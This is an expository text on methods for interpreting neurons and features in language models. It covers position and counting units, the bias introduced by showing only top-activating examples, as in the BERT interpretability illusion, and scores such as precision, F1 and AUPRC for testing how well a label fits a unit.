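A translation model writes its output one token at a time and must produce an end-of-sentence token at the right point, so counting words is useful. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) found word-counting hidden units in LSTM translation models. The activation of such a unit falls with each word of the source sentence the encoder reads, then rises as the decoder writes the translation. The probability of the end-of-sentence token jumps at around the time the activation returns to zero.

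Suppose each source word lowers the activation by 0.05 and each translated word raises it by 0.05. A 12-word sentence takes the activation from zero to −0.6, and 12 words of translation bring it back to zero. If the target language usually needs a fifth more words, an increase of about 0.042 per translated word would bring the activation back to zero after 14 or 15 words.

This unit's activation gives the word index during reading and roughly the number of words still to come during writing, even though the decoder works from left to right and hasn't yet chosen those words. Highlighting only the source sentence would make the unit look like a plain word counter. The timing of the jump also suggests what the count is for, which the colours of unit 1903 don't. This is still only a correlation, because other units could follow the same schedule.

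### Position units in transformers

A recurrent network has to count tokens to track position, but a transformer of the GPT-2 generation doesn't, because it adds a learned position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Position here means the token's place in the whole input, which may be thousands of tokens long, rather than its place in the sentence.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for MLP neurons that follow this kind of position in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either at zero or active. They ran texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code through the models, and recorded how often each neuron was active at each position. Then they calculated the mutual information between position and activity:

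I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

T is the number of positions, fₚ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position p, and f is the share across all positions. If the neuron is equally likely to be active at every position, every fₚ equals f and all the logarithms are zero, so I is zero. If it is always active in one half of the positions and never in the other, I is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms.

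Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if I was above 0.05. This threshold is fairly low. A neuron that is active two thirds of the time in one half of the positions and one third of the time in the other passes with a score of 0.057, although the text must still have a large effect on it. The threshold also excludes some neurons whose activity depends entirely on position. A neuron that is always active on the first five tokens and never afterwards scores only 0.017, because so few positions are involved. The search therefore favours neurons whose activity changes over long stretches of text.

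The most striking neurons that Voita and colleagues found are convincing without a cut-off. Some are active if and only if the position falls within certain ranges, whatever the text is about. The researchers call them oscillatory because they switch on and off several times over the 2,048 positions. The second layer of the smallest model has ten strong ones. Their ranges have similar shapes but start at different places, so together they cover every position and none is redundant.

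Such a group can identify a position more precisely than any of its members can. For example, suppose neuron A is active on positions 1 to 4, B on 3 to 6 and C on 5 to 8. Then only A is active on positions 1 and 2, A and B on 3 and 4, B and C on 5 and 6, and only C on 7 and 8. Together the neurons divide the eight positions into four pairs, while each neuron alone divides them into two sets.

Highlighting a single sentence would not show that a neuron responds to word position. A thirty-token sentence is about 1.5% of the input, so a neuron that is active over long ranges of positions would usually colour the whole sentence or none of it. A researcher who saw a fully coloured sentence about the Security Council might well label the neuron "international politics". Moving the same sentence 500 tokens further into the text would be a quick way to catch the mistake.

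Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in the models below 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models have none. Their positional neurons follow more general patterns, such as being active only before or after some point. Voita and colleagues suggest that stronger models rely less on absolute position. That is plausible, but a larger model could also encode position across many neurons that each depend on it only a little, and a search for single neurons that switch on and off would not find them.

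The positional neurons a model develops also depend on its training. Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter models and found strong positional patterns after 50,000 batches, but oscillatory neurons only in the model trained for 300,000. A version trained without position vectors still developed neurons that were active before or after a certain point, but no oscillatory ones. A left-to-right model can get position information without these vectors. If an attention head gives equal weight to every token so far, the first token's weight is 1 at the first position, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, so that weight indicates the position.

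Gurnee and colleagues found position neurons among the universal neurons of GPT-2, the small share of neurons that separately trained models have in common. They plot average activation against token position, with a band for the spread, which shows the behaviour of such a neuron much better than coloured text. OPT uses ReLU and GPT-2 uses a different nonlinear function, so the finding doesn't depend on ReLU. But both families add learned position vectors at the input, and a neuron can easily detect position from these.

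Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention heads by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the residual stream doesn't receive position directly. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model that also compresses each token's content into a shorter vector for attention and handles position separately. Probes on the compressed vector identified the token, out of 32,768 possibilities, with 73% accuracy, but placed it in the correct sixteenth of a 128-token passage only 22% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. On the uncompressed vector, the position probe still reached only 37%. If a probe that reads the whole vector does this badly, a single unit is unlikely to show a clean gradient with position.

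Models may also depend less on stored positions than one would think. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models answer questions about relationships by looking up which name was in which position. If they do, swapping the position codes in their activations should reverse a relationship, so that the model answers "Beth has daughter Alice". The researchers made this swap, and the answers barely changed. The test covered relationships between people, and other tasks may well need position.

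### Counting characters in a Claude model

One such task is breaking lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails or source code. The model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last line break, but its input consists of tokens of varying length, without character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They replaced the line breaks in prose with new ones at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model had usually adapted to the width and predicted the breaks correctly.

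Counting characters seems ideal for a single counter like the line-length cell in the 2015 character model of *War and Peace*, but a linear probe can't establish that the model uses one. After the second layer (layer 1, counting from 0), one weighted sum of the residual stream explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count. A weighted sum can extract a single number from almost any orderly arrangement of vectors, so this result doesn't mean that the model stores the count along one line.

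Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the number of characters so far in a line along a twisting curve. They averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. They also found ten features that are each active over part of the curve. These features come from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, so they are directions in the model's activations, not individual neurons. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. At most counts two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strength gives the position between them. The ranges widen as the count rises, so the model is less precise late in a long line.

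They give two reasons why one number wouldn't be enough. The first is resolution. If 150 values are evenly spaced along a single axis, the largest is 150 times the step between them, and transformers handle that range badly because they repeatedly rescale their vectors. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If both quantities are single numbers, 40 characters in a 50-character line gives 2,000, and so does 20 characters in a 100-character line, although the first line has 10 characters left and the second has 80. Suppose instead that each quantity is a direction in a plane, turned by one degree per character. The product of two such vectors of length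 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends only on the difference between the count and the width. If the head first turns the count forward by five degrees, the product is highest when five characters are left, at any line width. Claude's attention heads do something similar, with more dimensions. In a plane alone, the product would change too little, since the cosine falls only from 1 to 0.985 as the number of characters left goes from 5 to 15. A path that bends more sharply gives a clearer difference.

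Even so, the model uses several of these heads, each tuned to a different distance from the end of the line. One of them responds similarly when 5 or 17 characters remain, and the others distinguish the two cases. The model also uses several heads to produce the count itself. Five attention heads in the first layer together predict it with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Each head starts from an estimate of about four characters per token and corrects it for longer or shorter tokens. The output of a single first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, and only the sum of several heads' outputs forms a curve.

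Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions at an early layer greatly increased the prediction error where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the count at the end of one 42-character line with the average vector for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Both tests would have given less clear results on a single unit, because no single unit holds the count.

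Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have to use other models for replication. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* provides code to run the line-breaking test and layer-by-layer probes on models with public weights.

Coloured text can still help with this kind of code if it is printed with its original line breaks in a fixed-width font. Text coloured by the feature for 35 to 55 characters would then have a coloured column running down the page, whereas the same colours would look random in a continuous paragraph. Gurnee and colleagues similarly could not tell apart dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks when they looked through the examples that activated them. The differences became clear only when they ran the features on text they had wrapped themselves, where they knew the width and the character count at every token.

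## Choosing the sentences to show

A highlighted figure has room for perhaps ten sentences, while the corpus may contain hundreds of thousands, so the researcher's choice of sentences can determine what the unit seems to do. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 tokens in a corpus of a million. It is strongly active on the 500 that are names of months and weakly active on the other 9,500, which have nothing obvious in common. Its ten strongest examples will all be months, so the unit will seem to respond only to months. Ten of its active tokens drawn at random will usually include at most one month, so they will suggest no pattern.

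### Four ways to choose

The sentences in Dalvi and colleagues' best-known figure look hand-picked, since each contains a neat instance of the property. Hand-picked sentences are good for explaining what a label means, and researchers have to write their own sentences to get minimal pairs. But such sentences are weak evidence for the label, even when the researcher is honest. The imaginary month unit is active on only 1% of tokens, so in about four out of five 25-word sentences that mention one month, the month would be the only coloured word.

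A researcher can avoid choosing sentences by printing the first ones in the test set. Bau and colleagues did this for their list-number unit, so their figure included sentences that could have contradicted the label. The method works less well for rare properties. Ten sentences of 25 words have about a one in eight chance of containing any of the 500 months, so the figure would probably show two or three faintly coloured words and no months. The first sentences of a test set also often come from one document and share its subject.

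Top-activating examples solve the problem of rarity, because a program searches the whole corpus for the tokens or sentences on which the unit is most active. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan's 2009 work on image networks, which adjusted an image step by step until it activated a unit as strongly as possible. But the ten strongest examples are a tiny, unusual part of what the unit does, in this case one in a thousand of its active tokens. They also leave out strongly negative activations, so a list for Dalvi and colleagues' unit 1902 would include its present-tense verbs but none of its past-tense ones.

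Sampling from the whole range of activation also shows the weak responses, so readers can see where a label stops working. But it takes more space, and many of the examples are dull. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research that compared ways of choosing examples when a language model writes the labels. Top examples led to concise, specific labels that missed much of the range. Random examples led to labels that covered more varied contexts, and examples spread evenly over the range could lead to labels that were too broad.

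### Lists of top words

A word list is an even shorter version of the top-activating examples. The researcher ranks words by how strongly they activate the unit and prints the top ten without their sentences. Dalvi and colleagues give three such lists for their English–French model and say the lists provide quick insights into what a unit has learned.

| Unit | Label | Top ten words |
|---|---|---|
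| 1925 | Month | August, July, January, September, October, presidential, April, May, February, December |
| 1960 | Negation | no, No, not, nothing, nor, neither, or, none, whether, appeal |
| 1590 | Cardinality | 50, 10, 51, 61, 47, 37, 48, 33, 43, 49 |

The lists make the labels plausible, but each leaves something unexplained. For example, "Presidential" ranks above four of the months on its list, possibly because it often occurs next to a date in United Nations documents and the encoder uses the words on both sides. Reading the sentences would show whether this is the reason.

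Seven of the ten words for the negation unit are negative. "Or" and "whether" could be there because of the phrase "whether or not", and the unit may be responding to a nearby negation. They would also fit a unit for alternatives or open questions. "Appeal" is harder to explain. If the ranking uses each word's average activation, a word that occurs once can make the list with a single high activation, while "not" needs a high average over thousands of occurrences. Setting a minimum number of occurrences would fix this. The list also lacks "never" and "without", and a reader can't tell whether they ranked just below the top ten or don't activate the unit at all.

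Every word listed for unit 1590 is a two-digit number. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the unit activates when a word is a number, but the list contains no "7", "2015" or "five". "Two-digit number" fits the list better, and "paragraph number" might too, since these documents have many numbered paragraphs.

### One unit in three corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), by a team at Google, is the best-known warning about top-activating examples. The team used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT reads a special marker at the start of each sentence, and the team used the final layer's vector at this marker to represent the whole sentence. A "neuron" in their study is one of the 768 numbers in that vector, so each neuron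 has a single activation per sentence.

For unit 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date, such as 16 June 2006 or 15 September 1940, and described an event. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. A researcher who had only the Quora questions would have labelled the unit "song meanings" and had no reason to doubt the label.

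To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set had something in common. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen unit. Others were the top ten for a random direction, which scores each sentence by a random weighted sum of all 768 units. The rest were random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

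| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The most important result is that the top ten sentences for a random direction had a pattern as often as those for a single unit. The patterns were also equally strong, covering about seven of the ten sentences in both cases. Nobody would expect a random mixture of 768 units to stand for a concept, so a clear pattern among a unit's top examples is poor evidence that the model uses that unit for that concept. The patterns also changed with the corpus. Across the four corpora, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit, after merging descriptions with the same meaning.

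### Why the patterns appear

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each corpus is a narrow slice of English. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only BERT's vector. The highest-scoring questions and the highest-scoring sentences from novels can therefore lie far apart, even though both are far along the same direction. The size of the activations also differs between corpora. When they compared two corpora on the same unit, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In all other cases, all ten sentences from one corpus scored higher than all ten from the other, so merging the corpora before taking the top ten would often leave one of them out completely.

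Another cause, called local semantic coherence, is that similar sentences have similar vectors. If a question about a song happens to score highest in some direction, other questions about songs lie close to it and score nearly as high. The top ten will then share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with songs.

They tested this by comparing how close the top ten sentences are to each other with how close each one is to its nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale where 1 means the two distributions are identical, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). They concluded that the patterns come primarily from local coherence, but because both overlaps are small, the result better supports the weaker claim that local coherence plays some role.

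The third cause is differences between annotators. One found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, while two others found fewer than 0.6. Some people evidently see patterns more readily than others, and a researcher who labels units alone cannot notice this.

The illusion remained after removing the 1% of questions farthest from the rest, and even the farthest 10%, so outliers alone don't explain it. But that 1% took up 48% of all the top-ten places, and one Quora question about slang in a Dr. Dre song made the top ten for 56 units. Outliers are still worth looking out for, because a researcher who browses many units may keep reading the same few sentences.

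### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

BERT's directions may still be meaningful despite these findings. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might represent a concept such as mathematics. With a global concept, sentences about mathematics become more common as one moves in a certain direction from any starting point. With a dataset-level concept, this happens only in the region where sentences from one corpus lie. With a local concept, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, and no direction leads to more and more of them.

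They looked for such directions across the whole range of activation. They sorted the sentences in a corpus by a unit's activation, divided them into fifths and counted how often a given word occurred in each fifth. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" becomes steadily rarer as the activation of unit 275 rises. If a word has nothing to do with a unit, its five counts will rise at every step or fall at every step in only 2/5!, or 1.7%, of cases. In each corpus, this actually happened in between 23% and 30% of cases.

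Only 1.9% of the word-unit pairs passed in all four corpora. Chance would give less than one in ten million, so some global directions do exist, but most links that hold in one corpus fail in at least one other. Some of these failures are probably noise, because the test included words with as few as 100 occurrences in a corpus, or about 20 per fifth. With counts that small, a mild but real trend will often break at one of the steps.

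A reader can miss even a global concept in a list of the ten highest-scoring sentences. If a direction combines ten global concepts and each sentence expresses only one of them, the list might contain one example of each, and the reader would see no pattern.

### How far the BERT result carries over

*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2022) discusses this study as work on feed-forward layers, but the study's units are coordinates of the final layer's output. In theory, these coordinates have no special status, since rotating them need not change what the model computes, so it is not very surprising that they did no better than random directions. MLP neurons might do better, and the test would be easy to repeat with random mixtures of the neurons in one layer.

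Word-by-word colouring also gives the reader more information. A sentence vector summarises the whole sentence, so a single activation doesn't show which words matter. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested repeating their analysis with individual tokens. However, narrow corpora are a problem for any kind of unit, and tokens in similar contexts have similar vectors, just as sentences do.

Neo and colleagues reply that their next-token neurons may avoid the illusion, because a neuron that promotes the word "go" should do so whatever the text is about. They also took their examples from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic papers. They examined 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head, and in 46 of them the top prompts came from at least three parts of the Pile.

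This argument is reasonable for a special group of neurons, but it has limits. Neo and colleagues looked only at the strongest activations, and they acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text. They also pooled the parts of the Pile instead of comparing each part's own top examples. Finally, they found that different contexts activate the same neuron, so a consistent output doesn't guarantee that the inputs are consistent.

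Ordinary MLP neurons seem less consistent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 50 random neurons with 50 random features from a sparse autoencoder. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

### Newer tests of top-activating examples

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) tested MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its method, PRISM, takes 1,000 excerpts spread over the top 1% of a neuron's activations and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then labels each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. OpenAI had earlier described neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. Someone who highlighted only a few sentences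 containing "a" and "an" could easily have thought the neuron responded just to articles.

PRISM always produces five groups, so the labels need checking. The researchers generated texts to fit each label and measured how often the neuron was more active on them than on ordinary text. Guessing would give 50%. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five labels scored 85% and the average label 65%, about the same as the 64% for an older method that gives each neuron one label. The best label still scored 68% when the groups were formed from random sentences, so part of the best label's advantage comes from having five attempts. For Llama, the average label scored only 52%. Looking beyond the top ten can reveal more real patterns, but many of the extra labels describe very little.

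PRISM also ranks excerpts of 512 tokens by their average activation. A single activation of 10 adds only 0.02 to that average, so the excerpts chosen for a neuron that responds strongly to one rare word could easily lack that word.

Sentences below the top 1% are also worth examining. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts tended to occupy different parts of the activation range of prominent neurons in Llama, with limited overlap. If a neuron's activation is usually between 4 and 6 for one topic and between 1 and 3 for another, its top examples will show only the first, however many the researcher prints.

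The top examples in a corpus may activate a unit far less than other text could. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used a model to generate texts for 512 sparse autoencoder features. For 31% of the features, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens. For another 11%, none of the eight activated the feature at all, so generated text is better as an addition to a corpus than as a replacement.

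In the most direct test of how much the choice of text matters, Van der Ben and colleagues labelled and scored sparse autoencoder features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using repeated random draws of examples from four corpora. They then compared lists of the ten best-explained features. With three of their four scoring methods, the lists from two draws of the same corpus overlapped about as much as they would by chance, or less. The labels from different draws remained similar in meaning, though, so much of the instability may come from the scoring. The corpus also affected which features they could study. Of the sampled Pythia features, 258 had at least one example in text from the Pile, but only 215 did in the same amount of text from Wikipedia.

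### A sampling recipe

With only a little more work, the researcher can get a better sample by taking the same number of tokens from at least three different kinds of text, such as novels, encyclopedia articles and computer code. The researcher then ranks the sentences in each corpus separately. A label that fits in only one corpus can still be useful if it names that corpus.

Within each corpus, the researcher then draws examples from fixed quantiles of activation. One option is ten tokens from the top 0.1%, ten from the next 0.9% and ten from the next 9%, plus a few from the remaining 90%. Ideally, the researcher sets these bands before looking at any text, draws at random within them, and takes no more than one token from each document. If a unit has negative activations, the researcher also needs the same bands at the bottom of the distribution. A ReLU neuron may output zero on most tokens,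 so its quantiles should cover only the tokens on which it is active, and the caption should give the share of all tokens that these make up.

The bands differ greatly in size, so counting the examples that fit a label would be misleading. Suppose the label fits all ten examples in the top band, six of ten in the next and one of ten in the third. It fits 17 of the 30 examples, or 57%. Weighting each band by its size gives (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% + 9 × 10%)/10, or about 15% of the top tenth of tokens.

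The last step is to choose sentences that have the property, whatever the unit's activation, because a sample chosen by activation contains few of the cases that the unit misses. For the negation unit, the researcher could take 50 random sentences containing "not", "never" or "without" and print the ones in which the unit stays close to zero on that word. It is also useful to include sentences with similar properties, since the unit may respond to those too. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five features whose labels referred to different aspects of coffee, and found that all of them were active on every category of coffee terms and not clearly more active on their own.

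*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a wrong label that this step can catch. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all. Texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Developers use Dart to build web applications, so the feature's top examples could easily fit both labels. Only texts about web development that don't involve Dart could show which label was wrong.

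## Measuring how well a label fits a unit

A label makes a prediction about every token in a text. For example, "past tense" predicts that a unit is active on "held" and inactive on "meeting", "the" and the full stop. If a person or a tagger has marked every past-tense verb in the text, a researcher can count how often the unit's activity matches the marks. It is harder to choose a score on which a bad label can't do well, and to find out how well a much less interesting explanation would have done.

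### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, 400 of them past-tense verbs, and the unit counts as active when its activation is above some threshold. The unit is active on 300 of the verbs and on 500 other tokens.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verbs | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Other tokens | 500 | 9,100 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

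Precision is the share of the unit's active tokens that have the property, which is 300/800, or 0.375. Recall is the share of tokens with the property on which the unit is active, which is 300/400, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.50

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a unit can't get a good F1 just by being active often. A unit active on all 10,000 tokens would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.04 and an F1 of 0.08.

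Accuracy is much less useful here. The unit and the marks agree on 300 + 9,100 tokens, an accuracy of 94%. Answering "no" for every token without looking at the unit would give a higher accuracy, 96%, because only 4% of the tokens are past-tense verbs.

A unit that was active on random tokens would have a precision equal to the base rate, about 0.04. This unit's precision of 0.375 is more than nine times that. The unit is clearly related to the past tense, but most of the words it highlights would not be past-tense verbs.

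Precision depends on the mix of tokens in the test. Suppose the researcher keeps the 400 verbs but draws only 400 of the other tokens at random. The unit is still active on 300 verbs, but on only about 21 other tokens. Precision rises to 0.94 and F1 to 0.83, although the unit hasn't changed. Balanced tests like this are common. Fan and colleagues used equal numbers of words with and without each part of speech, so guessing would be right half the time. Such results are fine for comparing methods, but they are a poor guide to how clean a highlighted page of ordinary text will look.

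The score also depends on the threshold. With a higher one, the unit might be active on 200 verbs and 100 other tokens, giving a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.57. Trying many thresholds and reporting the best result can inflate the score, so the researcher should choose the threshold on one text and calculate the score on another. Some scores don't require choosing a threshold. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. Correlation uses the raw activations. It can handle a unit like Dalvi and colleagues' unit 1902, which has opposite signs for two kinds of verb, if the label is coded as +1 for one kind, −1 for the other and 0 for all other tokens.

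### Scores that fail on rare properties

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such scores by deliberately making good labels worse. Their missing labels test removes a random half of a label's marks, which is like narrowing "pet" to "dog". Their extra labels test doubles the number of marks by adding random ones, which is like widening "pet" to "animal". A sound score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that matched their labels perfectly.

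Only five scores passed: F1, correlation, AUPRC, cosine similarity, and intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of tokens that are both active and marked, divided by the number that are active or marked. In the past-tense example it is 300/900, or 0.33. IoU always ranks labels in the same order as F1, so there is no need to report both.

Accuracy failed both tests, mainly because it barely changes when there are errors on rare properties. Suppose a month name occurs four times in 10,000 tokens and a unit is active on exactly those four. Adding four wrong marks lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.96%, but lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67. For simulated units that were active on more than 10% of inputs, nearly every score could detect the extra marks. Units in language models are often active on a far smaller share of inputs.

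One score failed to detect the extra marks, however common the property was. This score is the share of a unit's active examples that fit the label, called precision above. (Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the label as predicting the unit. F1 is the same either way.) People estimate this share when they read a list of top-activating examples, so they can miss that a label is too broad. For example, everything that activates a pet unit is an animal, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score even though it also covers animals that aren't pets.

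One extremely broad label on Neuronpedia describes a unit as a general detector of words, as opposed to punctuation and spaces. Practically every token that activates the unit could fit this label, but so could most of the tokens that don't. Only measuring recall, the share of word tokens that activate the unit, would show that the label is too broad.

Tests on generated text have the opposite bias. If a language model writes sentences about dogs and the unit responds to them, "dog" looks like a good label even if the unit also responds to cats, which the test doesn't check. The scores for PRISM's five labels per neuron came from this kind of test.

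Passing both tests doesn't make a score good, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with a known function, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and checked whether correct labels scored higher than wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, AUPRC 0.84, F1 0.81 and accuracy 0.72. Correlation probably did better than F1 because F1 uses a threshold, which discards the difference between weak and strong activations. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, which makes it risky for units whose baseline activation isn't zero.

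### What to compare the score with

Even a well-chosen score should be compared with the scores of other units. If the best unit for the past tense has an F1 of 0.50 and the second-best has 0.48, calling the first one "the past-tense unit" is misleading, but the name is easier to defend if the second-best has 0.20. Bau and colleagues found both situations when they looked for bracket units in their translation models.

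The same applies to rival labels for one unit. Knauer and colleagues describe a unit associated with a diagnostic code for disorders of fluid and electrolyte balance. Its association with the neighbouring code for volume depletion was 0.12 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison is more informative than one with an unrelated diagnosis, because a wrong label is most likely to be slightly too broad or too narrow.

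A less obvious comparison, which often makes a unit's score look less impressive, is with a baseline that uses only word identity. The researcher makes a table of each word's most frequent tag and uses it to label new text, ignoring the context. If this table finds past-tense verbs with an F1 of 0.90, a unit with an F1 of 0.50 doesn't show that the model has learned any grammar. The unit might only be active on a few dozen common verbs. Scoring it separately on words such as "cut", whose tag depends on the context, would help show whether it responds to more than word identity.

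Comparing a single unit with all the units together shows how much the single unit leaves out. The best-known case is the sentiment unit in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network, an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then ran IMDB film reviews through it, took the memory values at the end of each review, and trained a classifier on those values to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One unit stood out in the classifier's weights.

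| Method | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
|---|---|
| Threshold on the sentiment unit | 92.30% |
| Classifier with all 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| Classifier with word sequences, no neural network | 91.87% |

Accuracy is a reasonable score here because half the test reviews are positive. Adding the other 4,095 units raises it by only 0.58 percentage points, and Radford and colleagues conclude that the one unit holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment. The small gain shows only that the other units add little to that unit, since they could still duplicate much of its information. Training a classifier on those 4,095 units alone would show whether they do.

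In the third row, counting short word sequences does nearly as well as the unit, so most of these reviews are easy to classify from their wording. The score uses only the activation at the end of each review, so it doesn't measure how well the colours fit the text before that point. Radford and colleagues print six coloured reviews in which the unit seems to follow the sentiment from passage to passage, but they drew these from a set of 100 high-contrast reviews.

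### Retraining a classifier on some of the units

For parts of speech, Dalvi and colleagues used a classifier to rank the units by how much they seemed to matter, then trained new classifiers on only the top or bottom tenth. The table compares the results for English parts of speech in the translation model with those for German, for semantic tags (labels for meaning, such as "location"), and for a language model. The last column gives the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent tag.

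| Model and task | All units | Top tenth | Bottom tenth | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English parts of speech | 93.5% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 91.6% |
| Translation, German parts of speech | 93.6% | 91.4% | 77.1% | 89.3% |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 90.1% | 85.6% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| Language model, English parts of speech | 92.9% | 85.8% | 62.4% | 91.6% |
| Language model, German parts of speech | 92.3% | 87.2% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
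| Language model, English semantic tags | 86.0% | 78.9% | 67.8% | 84.2% |

The top tenth of the units beats the most frequent tag in only two of the six rows. The strongest evidence that the units represent more than word identity comes from the translation model's semantic tags, where all the units together beat this baseline by 5.9 points. For English parts of speech, the lead is only 1.9 points. The classifiers fail to beat the baseline in two cases, French parts of speech in the language model and French word forms in the translation model (88.0% against 89.5%), though Dalvi and colleagues describe only the first as an exception.

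The bottom tenth of units does much better when the classifier is retrained. When Dalvi and colleagues kept the original classifier and set all the other units to zero, the bottom tenth scored 54 points below the top tenth on English parts of speech in the translation model. Retraining narrowed this gap to 8.5 points. The original classifier had learned to use the lower-ranked units for small corrections, which are useless without the units they correct. A retrained classifier can give the lower-ranked units new weights. Retraining therefore shows what information the units contain, whereas zeroing shows which units one particular classifier relies on.

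The gap between the top and bottom tenths averages 25.5 points in the language model and 12.8 in the translation model. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models spread information over more units, but add that the difference may come from the architecture, since their translation encoder reads in both directions and their language model in only one. The language model probably also has half as many units for this reason. A tenth would be about 100 units instead of 200, which alone could make the bottom tenth look worse.

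The score a single unit can reach depends on how widely the information is spread across units. In Dalvi and colleagues' translation models, the names of months depend mainly on a couple of units, so a month unit could plausibly have both high precision and high recall. A noun unit may have high precision but is likely to miss many nouns, because information about nouns is spread across dozens of units. The label "noun" can still be correct for such a unit despite low recall, but a label for the kind of noun it responds to would be better.

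The number of units also depends on how finely the researcher divides the labels. Dalvi and colleagues found separate units for singular and plural future-tense verbs when they used detailed grammatical tags, but these corresponded to a single unit when they used one tag for the future tense. It is safer to call a property localised if a slightly finer or coarser version of the label gives the same result.

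### A good classifier or a good ranking

A classifier's success with a handful of units may be due to the units or to the classifier itself, so Antverg and Belinkov tested each ranking with two kinds of classifier. One, which assumes that each unit's activations follow a bell curve, was usually more accurate but had lower selectivity, meaning it memorised words more. Memorising works particularly well for parts of speech, because pronouns, determiners and other function words form short, fixed lists. For some other properties, few of the informative units followed a bell curve. The bell-curve classifier then got worse as it received more units, and sometimes did worse than always choosing the most common label.

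Surprisingly, for small sets of units, the linear classifier did better with the bell-curve method's ranking than with its own. So a method with a weak classifier can still rank units well for some purposes. To compare rankings fairly, the researcher should use the same classifier for all of them and include a random ranking. Memorising the vocabulary is a much smaller problem when scoring one unit with a threshold, because a threshold is a single number.

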